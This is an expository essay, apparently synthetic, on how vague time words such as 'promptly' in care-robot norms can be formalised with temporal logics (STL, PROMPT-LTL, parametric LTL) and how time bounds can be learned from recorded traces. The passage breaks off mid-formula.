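# Vague time expressions such as "promptly" in norms for robots, and how temporal logic can handle them

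## What "promptly" leaves open when a norm is written in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating that something must always hold, must happen eventually, or must happen within a certain interval. Engineers write requirements for machines in these languages so that a program can check the machine's behaviour against them. Researchers have since applied the same tools to norms, which are rules about what an agent ought to do, may do or must not do in a given situation. Many everyday norms contain vague time expressions, such as "come promptly", "answer soon" or "wait a while before you knock again". People follow such norms without measuring the time, but a robot that uses temporal logic to follow them needs a condition it can check, usually a number of seconds.

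When a norm says "promptly" without giving a time limit, a designer can require only that some limit exists, learn one from recorded behaviour, let compliance decrease gradually as the delay grows, ask people for a figure, or keep the vague word and judge each case by its circumstances. Choosing among these options requires some idea of what "promptly" leaves unspecified.

### The formula and its missing number

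Suppose a care robot in a residential home must follow the norm "when a resident calls, come promptly". A first translation is G(call → F arrive), where G means "always", the arrow means "if-then", and F means "eventually", that is, now or at some later moment. The whole formula means "at every moment, if a resident calls, the robot arrives then or later". A program checks whether this is true against a trace, a record of what happened and in what order. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) defines both G and F over traces that are plain sequences of states. These traces give the order of the states but not the time between them, so "eventually" covers arrival in the next state or the millionth.

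Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical time intervals to the operators. F[0,k] arrive is true at time t if the robot arrives between t and t + k, so the norm becomes G(call → F[0,k] arrive). STL formulas are about measured signals, so "arrive" can stand for "the robot is less than one metre from the resident".

Suppose a resident calls 20 seconds into the record and the robot arrives at 110 seconds, a delay of 90 seconds. The resident calls again at 600 seconds and the robot arrives at 840, a delay of 240 seconds.

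| Formula | First call (90 s) | Second call (240 s) | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(call → F arrive) | met | met | true |
| G(call → F[0,60] arrive) | missed | missed | false |
| G(call → F[0,120] arrive) | met | missed | false |
| G(call → F[0,240] arrive) | met | met | true |

The first row would read the same if the robot had taken a week. Worse, while the record is still running, no delay counts as a failure, because the robot may yet come. The other rows do rule out long delays, but each needs a value for k, and the norm contains none. The same two arrivals break the rule at 120 seconds and keep it at 240. Raising k can only turn a failure into a pass, never the reverse, so anyone who wants a compliant robot can get one by picking a generous number. (A formula with k still open is a template, and there are methods for filling it in from data.)

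In practice, engineers replace "promptly" with a number. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives sample rules for a robot that helps a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot must call emergency support within 4 minutes of detecting a person on the floor and within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm, and it must announce a meal within 10 minutes of mealtime. A hospital-style rule in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) requires a robot to examine a patient within 30 minutes of meeting them or, if it misses that deadline, to visit the patient within another 5 minutes.

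A value of k that looks harmless in one rule can make another impossible to obey. In the rules from Calinescu and colleagues, if a person on the floor does not assent to a call, the robot is temporarily banned from calling emergency support. If a smoke alarm goes off early in the ban, the robot must call within 2 minutes, but the ban forbids calling for that whole time. The researchers suggest cutting the ban to one minute.

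### Why an obligation to arrive needs a deadline

Soldà and colleagues distinguish obligations by when an agent must act. A punctual obligation must be met at once, as when the robot has to sound a chime the moment the call comes in. An achievement obligation, such as arriving at the bedside, must be met at some point before a deadline, so the robot breaks it only if the deadline passes with the goal unmet. A maintenance obligation binds continuously up to a deadline. For example, a robot that must stay beside a resident who has fallen until a nurse takes over breaks the obligation if it walks away at any moment before then.

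That is why many logicians hold that achievement obligations need deadlines. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, give the example of a seller who must hand over a receipt once the buyer has paid. Without a deadline, the seller can always promise to do it later, so nobody can ever identify a violation and the seller has little reason to act. They therefore write a norm as a triple of trigger, goal and time-to-fulfil, which for the care robot would be (call, arrive, k). They allow k to be zero, as when a hotel employee must immediately unlock the entrance for a waiting guest.

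"Promptly" rules out both k = 0, which would require the robot to be at the bedside already, and having no bound k, which would let it come next week. It doesn't specify which values of k in between are acceptable. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk point out that a deadline can also be an event. For example, the seller might have to produce the receipt before the buyer leaves the shop. But "promptly" doesn't specify an event either.

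A deadline leaves two further questions open. The first is whether a repeated call moves the deadline. If a fire alarm means "leave within 10 minutes", the deadline is set by the first ring and doesn't change as the alarm keeps ringing, but a person who repeats the same instruction over a loudspeaker two minutes later arguably moves it. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk build separate relations into their logic for the two cases. The care robot's formula treats calls like the alarm, so if a resident presses the button five times, the robot must still arrive within k seconds of the first press. The second question is what happens after a missed deadline. A debt survives its due date, but an obligation to deliver a wedding cake ends with the wedding. Coming to a resident is surely more like the debt, yet once k seconds have passed without an arrival, the formula is permanently false, whether the robot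 comes a second late or never.

### Borderline cases, context and disagreement

Even with the logic in order, "promptly" resists a number for more than one reason, and the reasons call for different repairs.

Philosophers usually count a word as vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. An arrival after 30 seconds is prompt. An arrival after an hour is not. Somewhere between them lie delays about which a competent speaker hesitates, and would go on hesitating with the exact time in hand. The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, turns this hesitation into an argument:

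1. An arrival 30 seconds after the call is prompt.
2. If an arrival after n seconds is prompt, so is an arrival after n + 1 seconds.
3. Therefore an arrival after 3,600 seconds is prompt.

The argument gets from 30 seconds to an hour in 3,570 one-second steps, none of which looks wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out what such an argument needs: a series of values ordered along the dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a word true of the first value and false of the last. "Prompt" meets these conditions when delay is measured in seconds. The argument also works in reverse, from "an hour is not prompt" down to "30 seconds is not prompt". The same entry quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on the "mañana paradox", in which it never matters whether one does an unwelcome task today or tomorrow.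 A robot that reasoned this way would keep putting off leaving by one more second, so any delay would be allowed, as with plain "eventually". F[0,120] blocks the argument by rejecting one step, since it counts 120 seconds as prompt and 121 as not prompt. Few people would say that the meaning of "prompt" puts the limit exactly there.

How long a delay "promptly" allows presumably depends on context, with a fall needing a faster response than a request for the newspaper. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) note in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* that "just" varies in a similar way. "I just brushed my teeth" suits an event some minutes old, while "I just celebrated my birthday" can suit one from a few days ago. An engineer can write a table of bounds, one for each kind of call, which helps but does not remove the borderline cases. The Stanford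 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that even when people are compared within one population, some are still borderline tall for that population. Similarly, some delays in responding to a fall at night are neither clearly prompt nor clearly late.

Speakers can also disagree about what a time expression covers. *Temporal Vagueness, Coordination and Communication*, by Klein and Rovatsos, describes four speakers with different ideas of "morning". For Anna it runs from getting up to lunch, for the pedantic Bart it runs from midnight to 11:59, and for Devendra, who works into the small hours, it has barely started at 10:30. Bart has no borderline cases, but a community of Barts, each with a sharp boundary in a different place, would still have no common boundary. Its members would disagree about the word even though none of them was in doubt about it. Klein and Rovatsos suggest that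 some of a word's vagueness may lie in this variation across speakers.

A word like "promptly" can still be useful when its users disagree about the interval it covers. In one simulation, five agents learned from experience when to turn up for a meeting "in the morning". Four settled on the same interval, while the fifth kept one that barely overlapped with it. The fifth agent's proposals still led to meetings about 80% of the time, against an average of 95% for the others. This is a toy model with rewards chosen by its designers, and how real people use time words is an empirical question, but the result suggests that a robot and a resident might get along with somewhat different bounds in mind.

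### What vagueness is not

"Promptly" is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean punctually, as in "the meeting began promptly at nine", or without delay, as in "come promptly". Asking the speaker settles which sense was intended, but not whether a borderline delay counts as prompt. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) illustrates the difference with invented words for numbers. Suppose a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, with nothing specified for 13, 14 and 15. That word is vague because its meaning is incomplete. A word with two complete definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", is ambiguous. A word that simply means "greater than 15" is neither, although it covers infinitely many numbers. "Within ten minutes" is similarly precise, although it allows a wide range of delays.

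Sources disagree on whether vagueness is a form of ambiguity. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, counts it as one, in which a word has many precise readings that lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". The Stanford entry on vagueness distinguishes the two because speakers can choose between the senses of an ambiguous word but cannot make a vague word literally mean something sharp just by intending it. If that is right, an engineer who writes k = 120 has replaced "promptly" with a neighbouring concept rather than discovered what it meant, and others can fairly ask whether the replacement is simple, useful and close to ordinary usage.

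Vagueness also differs from uncertainty about when something will happen. The robot may not know whether the lift will be busy, and so whether the trip will take 80 seconds or 200. Timing the trip will resolve that uncertainty, but not the question of whether 130 seconds was prompt. Égré describes a judgment such as "Safia is tall" as typically involving uncertainty about both Safia's height and the threshold for "tall". These two uncertainties are easy to confuse in a robot, where both may be represented as probabilities. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, give the example that in winter a person is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but only the sundress makes the person dressed. Likewise, a robot may be almost certain to arrive within ten minutes, but that is not evidence that ten minutes is prompt.

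### Three theories of vagueness

Timothy Williamson defends the view that vagueness is ignorance. On this view, removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap, but nobody can know which grain. Likewise, there is a last prompt second, perhaps the 137th, and the second step of the sorites argument is false there. The boundary depends on how the whole community uses the word, which is too much for anyone to survey. Knowledge also requires a margin for error. Someone can know that 130 seconds is prompt only if 131 seconds is prompt too, so nobody can know that the last prompt second is prompt. Even supporters admit that the view is hard to believe, and critics ask what could set an exact boundary for such an imprecise word. In temporal logic, the view corresponds to an ordinary F[0,k] with one correct k that nobody can know, though a designer can estimate it and assign probabilities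 to nearby values. Kenneweg and colleagues explicitly follow Williamson when they model words such as "recently" with probability curves.

Fine holds that no hidden fact settles borderline cases. A borderline sentence is neither true nor false, and a vague sentence is true only if it is true under every admissible way of making it precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the admissible bounds for "promptly" run from 60 to 300 seconds. An arrival after 45 seconds is then prompt, one after 400 is not, and one after 120 is borderline. Yet "if 120 seconds is prompt, so is 110" is true, because it holds under every admissible bound. Fine puts great weight on such connections between borderline cases. A blob on the border of pink and red is not definitely either, but "the blob is pink and red" is false. The sorites argument fails because every admissible way of making "promptly" precise has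 a last prompt second, though not always the same one. An awkward consequence is that it is true that there is a last prompt second, but not true of any particular second that it is the last. In temporal logic, the theory roughly corresponds to replacing the single bound k with a range of bounds. Raising k never turns a pass into a failure, so it is enough to check the two ends of the range. A trace that passes at 60 seconds complies, one that fails at 300 does not, and the rest are undecided. However, the limits of 60 and 300 are themselves sharp, and ordinary usage supports them no better than it supported 120.

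Degree theories, which philosophers associate with Lotfi Zadeh and fuzzy logic, give each sentence a truth degree from 0 to 1. Let "prompt" be fully true up to 60 seconds and fall in a straight line to 0 at 300, so that an arrival after 120 seconds is prompt to degree 0.75. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, an if-then sentence falls short of full truth by the amount that truth drops from the "if" part to the "then" part. On the slope, "if an arrival after n seconds is prompt, so is one after n + 1 seconds" is therefore true to degree 1 − 1/240, or about 0.996. Each step seems true because it is nearly true, but 240 small shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. Critics ask what a degree of truth is, and what could make 0.75 right and 0.74 wrong. Fuzzy temporal logics can encode this approach because their operators use a curve over delay instead of a cut-off. Assadi and Inverardi already grade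 a care-robot norm in a similar way. The robot opens the curtains for an undressed user who is "highly distressed", and they compute the degree of distress from age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. However, they grade only the condition and treat the action as a plain yes or no, so their method would have to extend to the action to cover "promptly".

A designer can read a curve that falls from 1 to 0 as giving either probabilities or degrees of truth. Égré recounts that the mathematician Émile Borel proposed smooth curves for vague words in 1907 and read them as probabilities; fuzzy logic later used similar curves for degrees of truth. The two readings differ when conditions are combined. At 180 seconds, halfway down the slope, both can give "prompt" the value 0.5. The probability that the arrival was both prompt and not prompt is still 0, but the usual fuzzy rule gives a conjunction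 the lower value of its two parts, so the contradiction has a degree of truth of 0.5.

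## Requiring only that some time bound exists

A designer who cannot say whether "promptly" means 60 seconds or 300 can still require that some limit exist. Plain "eventually" does not guarantee a limit. Zimmermann (2012), in *Optimal Bounds in Parametric LTL Games*, points out that a system may answer every request and still double its response time with each one. For example, a care robot that took one minute to answer the first call, two for the second and four for the third, and kept doubling, would satisfy G(call → F arrive). Several logics rule this out by leaving k in "within k" unspecified and requiring only that some fixed value of k work for every call.

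### Leaving the number open

These logics extend linear temporal logic (LTL), which has G and F but no clock. A run of the system is an endless sequence of steps, and time is the number of steps. LTL can already express a fixed limit, since "arrives within two steps" is short for "arrives now, or at the next step, or at the one after". But the designer has to know the limit, and *From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2007) gives reasons why designers often don't. The limit may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, or change whenever the system changes. A large limit also produces a very large automaton, the state machine that a checking program builds from the formula. So designers commonly write F when they mean "within k steps" for some unstated k.

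*Parametric Temporal Logic for Model Measuring* (Alur, Etessami and colleagues, 1999) presents parametric LTL, in which a variable can stand for the unstated time bound. The care robot's norm becomes G(call → F≤x arrive), "every call leads to an arrival within x steps". The logic also has G≤y, "at every step for the next y steps". Given a model of the robot, the paper's algorithm determines whether any values of the variables make the formula true and, if so, finds the best ones, for instance those that make the largest bound as small as possible. *Parametric Quantitative Temporal Reasoning* (Emerson and Trefler, 1999) does something similar for computation tree logic (CTL), which describes a system's branching possibilities instead of its single runs.

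One variable is enough for "promptly". Lowering y or raising x never turns a pass into a failure. *Distributed PROMPT-LTL Synthesis* (Jacobs, Tentrup and Zimmermann, 2015) explains that anyone who only wants to know whether some values work can therefore set every y to zero and give every x the same value, the largest one needed. The norm "wait a while before you knock again" naturally translates to G(knock → X G≤y ¬knock), where X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". With y = 0, the robot has to hold off for only one step. Requiring only that a bound exists therefore captures almost none of the meaning of "a while", though it captures some of the meaning of "promptly".

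### One bound for every run

Kupferman and colleagues built their logic, PROMPT-LTL, around the one remaining variable. It extends LTL with an operator F_p, read "promptly eventually". A system satisfies a formula if there is a number k such that every run of the system satisfies the formula when each F_p means "within k steps". The same k must work for all runs.

Their example is a system with three states. Let q be some statement such as "the door is shut". In state a, q is true, and the system may stay in a or move to b. In b, q is false, and the system must move to c, where q is true and the system remains for ever. Every run satisfies F G q, "eventually q is true for good". How long that takes depends on how long the run lingers in a:

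| Steps spent in a | Wait until q is true for good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps |
| 10 | 11 steps |
| 1,000 | 1,001 steps |
| for ever | none |

Each run has its own bound, but no single k works for every run, because the run that spends k steps in state a needs a bound of k + 1. The system therefore satisfies F G q but not F_p G q.

The care robot's norm is simpler than this, and for a robot with finitely many states, F_p makes it no stricter than plain "eventually" does. If the robot could take more steps than it has states without arriving, it would pass through some state twice. It could then repeat that loop for ever and never arrive, so plain "eventually" would already fail. Kupferman and colleagues use this reasoning to show that in CTL the number of states always serves as a bound.

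The difference returns when the designer excludes some runs as unrealistic. Suppose the robot finishes any conversation before it answers a call, and the model lets a conversation go on for any number of steps. Some runs then consist of one endless conversation, and the designer excludes them with a fairness assumption that every conversation ends. The robot eventually arrives in all the remaining runs, but no single k bounds the wait in all of them. Jacobs and colleagues address this problem in systems of several processes, where a fair scheduler can still delay a process for any number of steps. They assume bounded fairness, which requires that each process gets its turn within some bounded interval and which F_p can express. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) extends the approach to systems with any number of processes.

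Requiring a formula to hold with probability 1, rather than on every run, does not always make it easier to satisfy. *Promptness and Fairness in Muller LTL Formulas* (Busatto-Gaston, Oualhadi and colleagues, 2024) studies formulas built from requirements that something happen again and again, never more than k steps apart. It proves that if a system satisfies such a formula with probability 1, then every run satisfies it. Suppose a robot must keep looking in on a resident but can be delayed by conversations that end with probability one half at each step. A thousand-step conversation is extremely unlikely on any given day, but an endless run will almost certainly contain one. The same is true of any other length, so the robot will almost certainly exceed any fixed k. This guarantee is stricter than most engineers would want. The paper also defines formulas that disregard an initial phase,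 so a robot could be erratic while settling in and still comply.

*Unifying Asynchronous Logics for Hyperproperties* (2024) expresses the demand without any number. Its logic can compare runs with one another, and the formula states that some request waits at least as long for its response as every other request does. That request's wait is the bound, and no such request exists if waits grow without limit.

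### Why the logic restricts negation

A larger k makes "not within k steps" harder to satisfy, so PROMPT-LTL allows "not" only in front of basic statements such as "call". It can still express the care robot's norm, because "if call, then promptly arrive" is equivalent to "no call, or promptly arrive". With this restriction, if one k works, every larger k does too, and a suitable k exists exactly when the waits have a limit.

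If the same variable could bound both an F and a G, a formula could require "no arrival from step 0 to step x" and "an arrival somewhere from step 1 to step x + 1". Together these force an arrival at exactly step x + 1, so a formula could demand events at exactly equal intervals all along a run. Alur and colleagues found that several natural extensions of their logic are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Parametric LTL therefore forbids using one variable for both bounds.

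Busatto-Gaston and colleagues report that a negated F_p is usually considered unnatural for modelling. It seems less unnatural for norms. "If the robot does not come promptly, it must alert a nurse" can be written without negating F_p, since it means that the robot either comes promptly or alerts a nurse. But "alert a nurse only if the robot has not come promptly" needs the forbidden negation. Parametric LTL can state this rule with a second variable, but then "promptly" can mean a different length of time in the rule about nurses than in the rule about calls.

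A related difficulty arises when a condition itself contains "promptly". A designer may want to say that if the lift always comes promptly, so does the robot. The robot's bound should then depend on the lift's, so Kupferman and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from requiring one bound on the robot's delay. For every bound on the lift's delay, there must be some bound on the robot's. They give an algorithm for this problem as well.

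### Testing for a bound without searching for it

Trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on would never prove that no bound exists. Kupferman and colleagues avoid the search by colouring the run. They add a statement g, true at "green" steps and false at "red" ones, so that the run divides into blocks of one colour. They then replace each F_p ψ, where ψ is whatever must happen promptly, with an ordinary LTL formula:

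(g → (g U (¬g U ψ))) ∧ (¬g → (¬g U (g U ψ)))

Here ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The formula requires ψ to happen no later than the second change of colour.

Suppose the robot arrives within 120 steps of every call. If every block is at least 120 steps long, the colour changes at most once during any wait, so the new formula is true. Conversely, if the new formula is true and no block is longer than 120 steps, every wait is at most 240 steps. The translation therefore preserves whether a bound exists, though the bound may double.

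LTL can require the colours to keep alternating for ever, which makes every block finite but sets no common limit on block length. That limit exists because the machine has finitely many states. In synthesis, a program has to construct a controller that satisfies the formula whatever its surroundings do, and the controller chooses the colours. If the controller has n states, a block of more than n + 1 steps would contain a repeated state, and suitable inputs could then keep the controller in that loop for ever without the colour changing. Each block therefore has at most n + 1 steps, and the controller satisfies the original formula with a bound of 2n + 2.

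In model checking, where the system already exists, the checker looks for a bad run in which every block contains a repeated state. Looping from that state back to itself enough times makes the blocks longer than any proposed k, so one such run rules out every bound. In the three-state example, state a is the one that repeats.

The extra guarantee adds little computational complexity. Model checking for PROMPT-LTL is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL: the memory needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and no problem solvable in polynomial memory is harder. The running time is linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. Deciding whether a controller exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. This worst case is forbidding, but it is the same for LTL, which lacks F_p.

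### Finding the smallest bound

A designer who learns that a bound exists will presumably want to know what it is. For a finished system, the algorithm of Alur and colleagues finds the smallest bound in polynomial space, so finding it is no harder, in the same broad sense, than checking a formula without bounds. Even the smallest bound can be enormous. Kupferman and colleagues describe a short formula requiring an n-bit counter to promptly reach its highest value, which takes over a billion steps with 30 bits.

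Synthesis is harder, because the program has to find the best bound that any controller could achieve. Zimmermann gives an algorithm that does this in triply exponential time, while deciding whether a bound exists takes doubly exponential time. An earlier version of the work gave a doubly exponential running time for finding the best bound, but the proof contained a mistake. The best bound can be doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

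In *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time*, Tentrup, Weinert and Zimmermann (2015) avoid the extra exponential in running time by accepting a bound up to twice the optimum. Their algorithm finds the smallest k at which some controller satisfies the coloured formula with no block longer than k, and returns 2k. If it first succeeds at 75, the best possible bound lies between 75 and 150 steps. They argue that this is often good enough, since the exact optimum depends on how finely the model divides time. Their prototype constructed controllers that share a resource among a few clients. They also found in their experiments that a tighter bound can require a larger controller, and proved that this trade-off is exponential for some specifications.

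Weinert and Zimmermann (2016), in *Easy to Win, Hard to Master*, found a comparable gap in a related family of games. A player can win these games without any memory but may need exponential memory to win with the smallest bound.

All these bounds count steps, but a resident's wait is measured in seconds. Zimmermann (2015), in *Parameterized Linear Temporal Logics Meet Costs*, instead attaches a cost to each step and bounds the total cost. If the costs are durations in whole seconds, x becomes a number of seconds, and both model checking and synthesis stay in the same complexity classes.

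### Ten years is also a bound

A robot that always arrives within ten years satisfies G(call → F_p arrive), though no English speaker would call that prompt. The formula is even less useful for testing recorded behaviour, because in any finite record where the robot answered every call, the longest delay can serve as k. In the earlier trace with delays of 90 and 240 seconds, for example, k = 240 works. PROMPT-LTL can be used to show that a design violates the norm, but records alone can never show that a robot broke it. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's complaint that nobody can identify violations of norms without deadlines therefore still applies once the robot is in use.

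Defenders of F_p can reply that it is meant only to exclude designs with no limit at all, leaving the choice of limit to a later step. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2019), in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, explain that one can ask whether a bound k exists or look for the best one. Tentrup and colleagues hold that synthesis for PROMPT-LTL should be treated as an optimisation problem from the start. The choice of limit can also come after deployment. Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Peled, in *Monitoring Parametric Temporal Logic*, leave the variables open while the system runs and update their best values as events arrive. Other methods fit the limit to examples of good behaviour, or score the robot lower the later it arrives. *Omega-Regular Robustness* (2025) compares traces that all satisfy "every request is eventually granted" without needing a number, and ranks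 those with shorter response times higher.

The reply is partly right, but finding the smallest k does not define "promptly". The smallest k describes what the robot can guarantee, given its speed and the length of the corridors. "Promptly" concerns how long a resident may be left waiting, and a long wait is not prompt just because the robot is slow. Designers can still use the smallest k to test any figure proposed later. If no controller can guarantee arrival in under 300 seconds, the robot will sometimes break a norm that requires arrival within 120 seconds, and the designer can find that out before anyone installs the robot.

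## Learning a sharp time bound from recorded behaviour

A designer could learn how long residents may have to wait, rather than how fast the robot can be, by looking at people who already follow the norm well. Suppose a home keeps a log of five calls that experienced carers answered, after waits of 20, 35, 40, 50 and 90 seconds. The carers had no specific number in mind, but parametric signal temporal logic (PSTL) offers a way to derive a time bound from the recorded waits.

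### Fixing the form and fitting the number

PSTL is STL with some of the numbers left open. Engineers normally start with a formula and check whether a trace satisfies it. Asarin, Donzé and colleagues introduced PSTL in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* to solve the reverse problem, in which they start with a trace and a template and compute which numbers would make the template true.

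For the care robot, the template is G(call → F[0,k] arrive). The people who run the home know that an arrival must follow every call, but they probably can't say whether the limit k is 80 seconds or 100. That value can be learned from the log. The result is one line that a nurse can read, dispute and change, and that a program can check against next week's log. A neural network trained on the same log might predict arrival times better, but nobody could read a norm from its weights. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues (2019) give much the same reason for learning STL formulas from data in *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques*. They note that standard machine-learning tools can classify the data, but that what the tools learn is often hard to interpret.

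The open numbers in a template are called parameters. A magnitude parameter is a threshold on a measured signal, such as p in "the carer is less than p metres from the resident". A timing parameter, such as k, is one end of a time interval. A parameter has positive polarity if raising it makes the formula easier to satisfy, and negative polarity if raising it makes the formula harder to satisfy. In the care robot's template, k has positive polarity.

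The validity domain of a template is the set of parameter values for which the template is true of the recorded traces. The 20-second wait satisfies the care robot's template when k is at least 20, and the 35-second wait satisfies it when k is at least 35. The template has to hold for all five calls in the log, and the longest wait is 90 seconds, so the validity domain is k ≥ 90.

The log gives no reason to choose 90 over 900, since both lie in the validity domain. Asarin and colleagues point out that the recordings contain only behaviour that occurred and that "nobody gives us impossible traces" to show where the limit lies. They therefore look for the smallest values in the domain, which give the strongest formula that the traces still satisfy. Here the tight bound is k = 90. This bound is fragile, because a sixth wait of 91 seconds would violate it. Asarin and colleagues note that tightness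 and robustness are conflicting goals, and that values deep inside the domain are sometimes safer.

Fitting a bound to recorded behaviour also gives some content to "wait a while before you knock again", which got almost none from the requirement that some bound exist. The template G(knock → G(0,k) ¬knock) forbids a second knock less than k seconds after the first. Here k has negative polarity, so the tight bound is the largest value that fits the recordings. If the recorded gaps between knocks are 25, 40 and 60 seconds, that value is 25. The standard examples in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, by Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), include a bound on "eventually", which has positive polarity, and a bound on "always", which has negative polarity.

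### Coming soon and staying long enough

A fuller template also requires the carer to stay, because a carer who looks into the room and leaves again has hardly responded to the call. This template is G(call → F[0,s1] G[0,s2] near), which means that after every call the carer is at the bedside within s1 seconds and then stays for at least s2 seconds. Raising s1 makes the formula easier to satisfy, and raising s2 makes it harder.

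Suppose the carer stayed for five minutes on each of the first four calls. On the fifth, the carer arrived 90 seconds after the call, left at 120 seconds to fetch a blanket, came back at 150 seconds and stayed for five minutes.

| Come within (s1) | Stay at least (s2) | True of all five calls? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 30 s | yes, and neither number can be stricter |
| 90 s | 60 s | no |
| 120 s | 30 s | yes, but 90 s would also do |
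| 150 s | 300 s | yes, and neither number can be stricter |

Two answers are now tight, (90, 30) and (150, 300). The first sets a stricter limit on arrival, and the second sets a stricter limit on length of stay. Such points form a Pareto front, the set of values at which no number can become stricter unless another becomes looser. With more varied data the front is a curve, or a surface when there are three parameters. The log does not determine which point on the front is the norm, so somebody has to decide whether residents are owed a brief early visit or a long later one.

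Polarity also makes the search fast, because with one parameter the program can use binary search. If the designer is sure that k lies between 0 and 600 seconds, the program first tests 300. The log satisfies the formula, so every larger value works too and only values below 300 still need searching. The program then tests 150, which works, and 75, which fails because of the 90-second wait. That failure also rules out everything below 75. Ten tests locate the tight bound to within a second.

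With two parameters, each test decides the result for a whole rectangle of pairs. Because the pair (120, 20) is true of the log, so is every pair that allows a later arrival and a shorter stay. The pair (100, 60) is false, which rules out every pair that demands an earlier arrival and a longer stay. The front lies in the remaining region, and the program keeps testing there until that region is thin enough. The time per test grows linearly with the length of the trace, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

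Asarin and colleagues also tried to compute validity domains exactly. They wrote the conditions on the parameters as linear inequalities containing "for some moment" and "for every moment", and removed those phrases algebraically. They tested this on a stabilisation formula, which requires that whenever a signal reaches a threshold, it falls back below it within some time and stays below it for some further time. Apart from the open threshold, the formula has the same shape as coming and staying. The computation took 3 seconds with 8 samples of the signal. With 16 it took about 84 seconds and produced 37,709 inequalities, and with 32 it had not finished after ten minutes. If a sensor records a carer's position once a second, 32 samples cover about half a minute. The approximate search handled the full signal of 1,024 samples.

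### Searching for slower cases in a simulation

Five calls may not include a bad day. If the designer has a simulation, a program can go looking for one. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, developed this approach for car controllers, where they had met requirements as loose as "signal should eventually settle". Their procedure repeats three steps:

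1. Find the tight values of the parameters for the traces collected so far.
2. Search the simulation for a run that breaks the resulting formula.
3. If there is one, add it to the traces and start again. If not, stop and return the formula.

In the care home, the first pass would give a bound of 90 seconds. The search might then find a simulated evening on which the lift is busy and the robot takes 140 seconds, so the next bound would be 140 seconds. This would continue until the search found no case in which the robot exceeded the current bound.

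The search uses a measure called robustness, which is positive when a formula is true of a trace and negative when it is false. Its size gives the margin. The program varies the simulation's inputs to try to push robustness below zero, which would give a counterexample. No algorithm can always find a counterexample when one exists in systems this general, so the final formula could still be false of a trace that the search missed.

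One of the experiments shows how much this matters for a time bound. Jin and colleagues wanted the shortest time for which an automatic gearbox stays in second gear after shifting into it. They ran the procedure with three different numbers of starting points for the search:

| Starting points | Simulations run | Learned minimum time in second gear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.1367 s |
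| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.0586 s |

The learned bound fell to about an eighteenth of its first value, although the gearbox stayed the same. Jin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to gears being whole numbers. Robustness then stays flat as the inputs change, so it doesn't show which direction to search. A norm about "arriving" would presumably have the same problem if the simulation recorded arrival only as yes or no. Recording the robot's distance from the bedside would help guide the search.

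When a template has several parameters, this procedure returns one point on the Pareto front, and the order in which the user lists the parameters determines which point. Jin and colleagues asked how quickly a simulated car could reach 100 miles per hour without the engine exceeding some speed. The learned time was 12.2 seconds when they tightened the time first and 49.9 seconds when they tightened the engine speed first.

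The procedure can also expose a fault. Jin and colleagues applied it to an industrial model of a diesel engine's air supply, to learn how long the intake pressure took to settle after a disturbance. The learned settling time was close to the end of the simulation, because the search had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating. The designers confirmed that this was a bug, caused by a wrong value in a lookup table. They recognised the number as absurd because they already had some idea of a reasonable settling time. If the learned requirement had been accepted without that check, the specification would have allowed the faulty behaviour.

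That is a reason for caution with norms. If the simulation is of the robot, the search moves towards the longest wait the robot can cause, so a slower robot would be given a more lenient norm. To learn what carers treat as prompt, the designer would need to simulate carers or deliberately cause slow responses to real calls, which no home should allow.

### Learning from good examples alone

*TeLEx*, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, presents a tool for a designer who has recordings of acceptable behaviour but cannot experiment. Like Asarin and colleagues, they want a formula that is true of every trace and tight. They call a formula tight to within ε if changing its parameters by at most ε can make it false of at least one trace.

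Jha and colleagues show that choosing the parameters that make a formula most robustly true does not give a sharp bound. In their example, a car begins a turn, and the template says that its speed falls to α or less within six seconds. The recorded speed falls to 8, so the robustness is 0 for α = 8, 2 for α = 10 and 992 for α = 1,000. Maximising robustness therefore favours α = 1,000, which makes the formula true but uninformative. Minimising the absolute value of robustness favours α = 8 instead, but the resulting function has a sharp corner at that value, which hampers optimisation methods that follow slopes. A search that ends slightly off target can also return a false formula. For example, α = 7.99 gives an absolute robustness of only 0.01, although the car never slowed that far.

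Their solution is a smooth score that is positive when the formula is true and highest when it is only just true. For a threshold with margin r, the score is

1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

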